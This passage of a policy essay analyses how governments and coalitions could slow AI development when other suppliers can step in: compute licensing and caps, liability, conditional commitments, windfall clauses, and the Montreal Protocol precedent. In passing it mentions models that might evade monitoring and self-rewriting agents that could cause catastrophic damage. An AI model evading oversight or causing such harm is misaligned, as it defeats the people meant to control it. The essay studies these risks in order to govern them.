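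A licensing scheme would require chip manufacturers to report their buyers, large data centers to register, and developers to get a license for any training run above a set size. Cloud companies would check their customers' identities, as banks do, and refuse unlicensed work. These checks are easiest for training, which is a long job for one identifiable customer. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that requests to a finished model are small and numerous, and that many come from other programs.

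A more ambitious scheme would limit how labs use the chips they already have. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company disclose how it divides its compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a lab uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would add about a year before the "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI. They think a year is probably too short to prevent a disaster, and would use it to set up something more durable.

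Cheating is a serious problem for this scheme. In the longer version, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method of logging each job couldn't withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. They believe extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how labs allocate compute, with outside evaluators checking the numbers from inside the labs.

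A cap on research could also make substitution easier. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Labs with that much spare capacity would be keen to fill it, so a customer Alder refused might quickly get a cheap offer from Birch. The cap slows the development of stronger models but does not stop a supplier from misusing the ones it has.

### Why training compute is a poor measure

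Most existing rules measure a model by the number of operations used to train it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) argued that this number has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, and some Claude models that advanced the frontier fell below California's threshold.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. Regulators could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but they would soon be supervising universities and small companies.

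Developers can also shift computing from training to use, because a model can improve its answers by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times. In Ansari's example, a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 when the model uses more computing on each question. Ansari examines 20 ways of governing AI at the time of use, 15 of which rely on technology that companies already have in production. None is adequate against a government that runs the model itself, and many are weak against someone running an open-weight model on private hardware. Monitoring individual requests also invades users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does.

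Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki for limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers refine it. A lower loss means better prediction. Kaplan welcomed the idea of sharing the data but found that loss has a similar defect. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

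| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three differ by 22 points but have almost the same loss, because OpenAI improved the later two through reinforcement learning. A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also warned that such a cap could push labs toward heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. He would combine tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to AI research. All three need evaluators inside the labs, so they are harder to apply to an uncooperative supplier than counting chips.

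*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post from the day after Kaplan's article appeared, called the compute figures bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. If 10^26 operations or fewer are enough to train a frontier model, a cluster too small to attract inspectors might soon be enough to train a dangerous one. A reply noted that Kaplan had described most of the year's models, not all, so the strongest may have used more compute.

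However, a single training run uses only part of a lab's research compute. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, cutting capability research from 64% of compute to 15%, with labor unchanged, would slow progress to about 52% of its former pace. METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI doing research, but Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for growth in compute. If that is right, a cap on total research compute would have much more effect than a threshold for single training runs.

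### Who would hold the switch

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants democracies to share chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards. This would remove many possible suppliers, but China, which has the most capable ones, would remain outside the coalition and have even more reason to make its own machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. It had not yet made working chips, and the government's target was 2028.

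In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for an international "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt frontier AI development anywhere in the world if governments decide to. They acknowledge that it would be difficult to build and would delay AI's benefits, including medicines that a stronger model might have helped find. They also see a medium risk that it would lock in a bad political order.

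An office that can deny chips to a reckless lab can also deny them to a critic of the government, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that officials may use such powers in a contract dispute. Amodei worries that AI cannot safely be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies". Courts, published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the risk of abuse, but they would also make it slower to cut off a reckless lab.

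### Rules that bind a whole market

A national law can remove Birch as a substitute for Alder if it restricts both equally. Amodei proposes regulating AI much as aircraft are regulated. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Suppliers abroad would remain, as would dangerous models below the threshold.

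A rule can also make things worse if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for customers. Both can work on safety, and the developer goes first.

In an invented example based on the simplest version of their model, each unit of safety brings in $4 million, which the companies split equally. Adding x units costs a company x² million dollars. With no rule, each adds one unit, since another would cost it more than its $2 million share. Now suppose a law requires the specialist to deliver at least 1.8 units:

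| Rule | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | $3 million | $3 million |
| Specialist must deliver 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | $3.6 million | $0.36 million |
| Developer must add 1.2, specialist must deliver 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | $3.36 million | $3.36 million |

The developer knows that the law will force the specialist to reach 1.8 anyway, so it stops working on safety and keeps the savings. The product ends up less safe than it would be with no law. A floor below 1.5 would change nothing, because the developer would earn more by continuing to work on safety. When the law sets suitable floors for both companies, safety rises and both earn more, since neither can leave the work to the other.

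The gain in profit depends on customers paying for safety, and they have little reason to when a catastrophe would mostly hurt strangers. The backfiring result is more worrying for AI policy, because lawmakers often find it easier to regulate the hospital or bank that uses a model than the lab that trained it.

### Promises that wait for enough rivals

Labs that don't want to stop alone could promise to stop once enough others have made the same promise. This differs from the competitor clauses in today's safety policies, which release a lab from its commitments if its rivals are careless.

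Suppose there are six labs. Slowing down costs a lab $10 billion in profit, and each lab that slows reduces the danger by an amount worth $3 billion to every lab. A lab that slows alone gains $3 billion and loses $10 billion. If three slow, each gains $9 billion, which is still too little, but if four slow, each gains $12 billion, for a net gain of $2 billion. The labs could therefore sign a promise to slow down that takes effect once four have signed. Signing early is safe, because nothing happens until the fourth lab signs. None of the four then wants to leave, since that would void the promise and forfeit the $2 billion.

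The other two labs do better by staying out. Each gets $12 billion of extra safety and pays nothing, whereas joining as the fifth member would leave it with $5 billion (15 − 10). Raising the threshold to six removes the incentive to stay out and gives every lab $8 billion, but then a single lab that thinks AI is harmless can block the agreement.

Substitution makes a low threshold less useful. If labs that don't sign take over enough work to undo half of the benefit, four signers would each give up $10 billion to gain only $6 billion. Five signers would also lose money, so only a promise by all six would be worth making. That promise would also need auditors, because a member could cheat during the monitoring lag, and it would face the same antitrust risk as any other agreement between the labs.

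### Paying the others to stop

In *Buy Coal!* (2012), the economist Bård Harstad proposed that a coalition of countries worried about the climate prevent leakage by buying the foreign deposits that other producers would otherwise open and leaving them in the ground.

Suppose coal sells for $60 a ton, and a country outside the coalition has a field that stays shut because mining it costs $62 a ton. When the coalition closes one of its own mines, the price starts to rise toward $64, and the foreign field becomes worth opening. But the field would earn its owner at most $2 a ton, so the coalition can buy the right to mine it for little more than that and leave it shut. If the next cheapest field costs $70 a ton to mine, nobody opens it, and no new mining offsets the coalition's cut.

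The coalition only has to buy the coal fields that are close to being worth opening, which are also the cheapest to buy. In Harstad's model, trading the right deposits produces a result as efficient as a treaty that every country joins. Somebody still has to provide the money. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground if other countries paid it $3.6 billion. By the time it gave up in 2013, it had received only about $13 million, because each possible donor could wait for the others to pay.

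For AI, a coalition might offer Birch $6 million to turn down the freight company, if Birch expected to make $5 million from the contract. That would be enough if Birch were the only substitute. But people can set up new AI suppliers to collect such payments, which they cannot do with coal fields. A team could download an open-weight model, rent computers for $2 million and announce that it too was ready to build the agents. If it also collected $6 million, it would be $4 million better off without having built anything. Ten such teams would cost the coalition $60 million, and an eleventh would have the same reason to apply.

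Something similar happened with industrial gases. A UN-backed scheme let factories earn carbon credits for destroying waste gases that warm the climate. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (2015), Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that factories had increased their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for destroying more of it.

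Payment is more promising for things that are scarce and slow to make. A coalition could buy up a year's output of advanced chips, or pay specialists with rare skills to work on safety. Even then, high prices would encourage manufacturers to build new factories, so the delay would last a few years at most.

### Making first place worth less

If the winner of the AI race had to share its winnings, each lab would have less reason to hurry. Under a windfall clause, AI companies promise to give away much of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leading team cuts back on safety to stay ahead of the next one. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs.

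For example, take a leader with a small advantage of 0.2 over its nearest rival, in a race where losing is 80% as bad as a disaster. Without a clause, it chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.8, or 25%. Suppose each lab values a dollar given to good causes at 60 cents. Their formulas then give:

| Share of the windfall pledged | Leader's safety level | Leader's expected value, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
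| None | 25% | 25 |
| Half | 40% | 32 |
| Five sixths | 100% | 67 |

The leader does best by giving away five sixths of the prize. It keeps much less money but is far more likely to survive. In many of the cases Bova and colleagues examine, labs have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous.

The winner might not pay. Bova and colleagues note that a company with a large enough windfall may be able to disrupt the courts that would enforce the clause. Investors could also object much sooner, because Anthropic's new shareholders bought a claim on the profits that the clause would give away.

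Gan's calculations also suggest that a smaller prize would help. If the prize falls from half to a quarter of what the labs will own at the end, racing labs cut capability research from 50% of their compute to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. But this addresses only the race, and Birch would still want the freight company's $50 million, because a windfall clause applies only to far larger sums.

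Mergers remove a substitute supplier. If Alder and Birch became one company, the freight company would have one fewer lab to buy from, and the merged lab's lead over the next competitor might be longer. OpenAI's 2018 charter included a milder commitment to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first and to help it instead. Gan's scenario is less dangerous with two labs than with three, but it holds each lab's compute fixed, so it doesn't show what happens when two labs pool their chips. A merger would also concentrate power and raise prices, and employees who disliked it could leave to found a new lab.

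In Gan's model, publishing all research immediately would end the race without merging any labs, and labs would choose the same tiny research share as under the common rule. But outsiders could use the findings too. A lab that published everything until the day it stopped would have almost no lead over a rival with enough chips, so stopping would gain almost no time. Plan A, the proposal backslashN discusses, addresses this by monitoring every cluster large enough to use the published algorithms. If frontier models need less compute than regulators had assumed, there will be many more such clusters to find.

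### Making the buyer responsible

A country can often regulate the customer even when it can't regulate a foreign supplier. Suppose the freight company expects the agents to save it $90 million, which is $40 million more than the $50 million fee. As before, the agents have a one in ten chance of causing $1 billion of damage. If the law makes the buyer pay half of any damage, its expected liability is $50 million. That exceeds the $40 million gain, so the purchase no longer makes sense, whether the seller is Alder, Birch or a lab on another continent.

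This works only if the company can pay. If it is worth $300 million, it can lose no more than that, so its expected bill is $30 million and it still gains $10 million by going ahead. Compulsory insurance fixes this. An insurer that would have to pay $500 million in one case out of ten must charge at least $50 million, and the freight company has to pay that before it can switch the agents on. If no insurer will take the risk, the requirement works as a ban, which might also keep out harmless systems that insurers don't yet understand.

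Insurance has limits for the largest disasters. American nuclear operators must carry $500 million of private cover for each site, and a shared pool brings the total to roughly $16 billion, after which Congress decides what to do. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion, and an AI catastrophe could cost more. If only buyers are liable, a lab may also leave safety to its customers, which is the problem Laufer and colleagues describe.

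Large buyers can act without a new law. A government could refuse to buy from any lab that sells self-rewriting agents to anyone. Birch would then risk losing a large public account for one private contract. In 1990 the three biggest tuna canners in the United States stopped buying tuna from boats that set their nets around dolphins. Dolphin deaths in the eastern Pacific fell from about 130,000 in 1986 to under 4,000 in 1993, although better fishing methods and an international limit also helped. Part of Mexico's fleet kept fishing around dolphins and sold its catch elsewhere. Buyers can also use their purchasing power against safety, as the Pentagon did when it demanded fewer limits on AI.

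### How the world stopped making CFCs

Refrigerators and spray cans once relied on CFCs, gases that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. A country that stopped making CFCs risked losing the business to one that continued. Governments overcame this problem with the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which combined several of the measures above.

The treaty would take effect only after at least eleven members, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. They did so in time for it to start in January 1989.

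Members then stopped importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped exporting to them. They also banned imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A manufacturer that moved to a non-member country could therefore sell only to non-members, and that market shrank each time another country joined. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this made membership self-reinforcing, because once enough countries had joined, the rest lost more by staying out.

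Poorer countries got ten extra years and, from 1991, a fund to cover their added costs. The fund started with $160 million for three years, rising to as much as $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and the fund has since spent more than $4 billion. To discourage sellers from entering the market just to collect the payment, the fund did not cover the cost of converting factory capacity installed after July 25, 1995.

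DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so the companies that made them stood to gain from a ban that would have ruined them without substitutes to sell. Some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce those too.

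Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol. By 2023 countries had phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty originally covered, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

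Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later, another team traced 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Researchers could detect and trace the emissions because CFCs escape into the air, where distant stations can measure them. A forbidden AI training job would be harder to detect from a distance, because a data center uses electricity and gives off heat whether it is training a model or answering users' questions.

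CFCs were also easier to give up because refrigerators work just as well with a different gas. The freight company might similarly accept agents that ask a person before rewriting their own code, if those agents cost only a little more. But a lab that wants to be the first to build superintelligence has no safer substitute.
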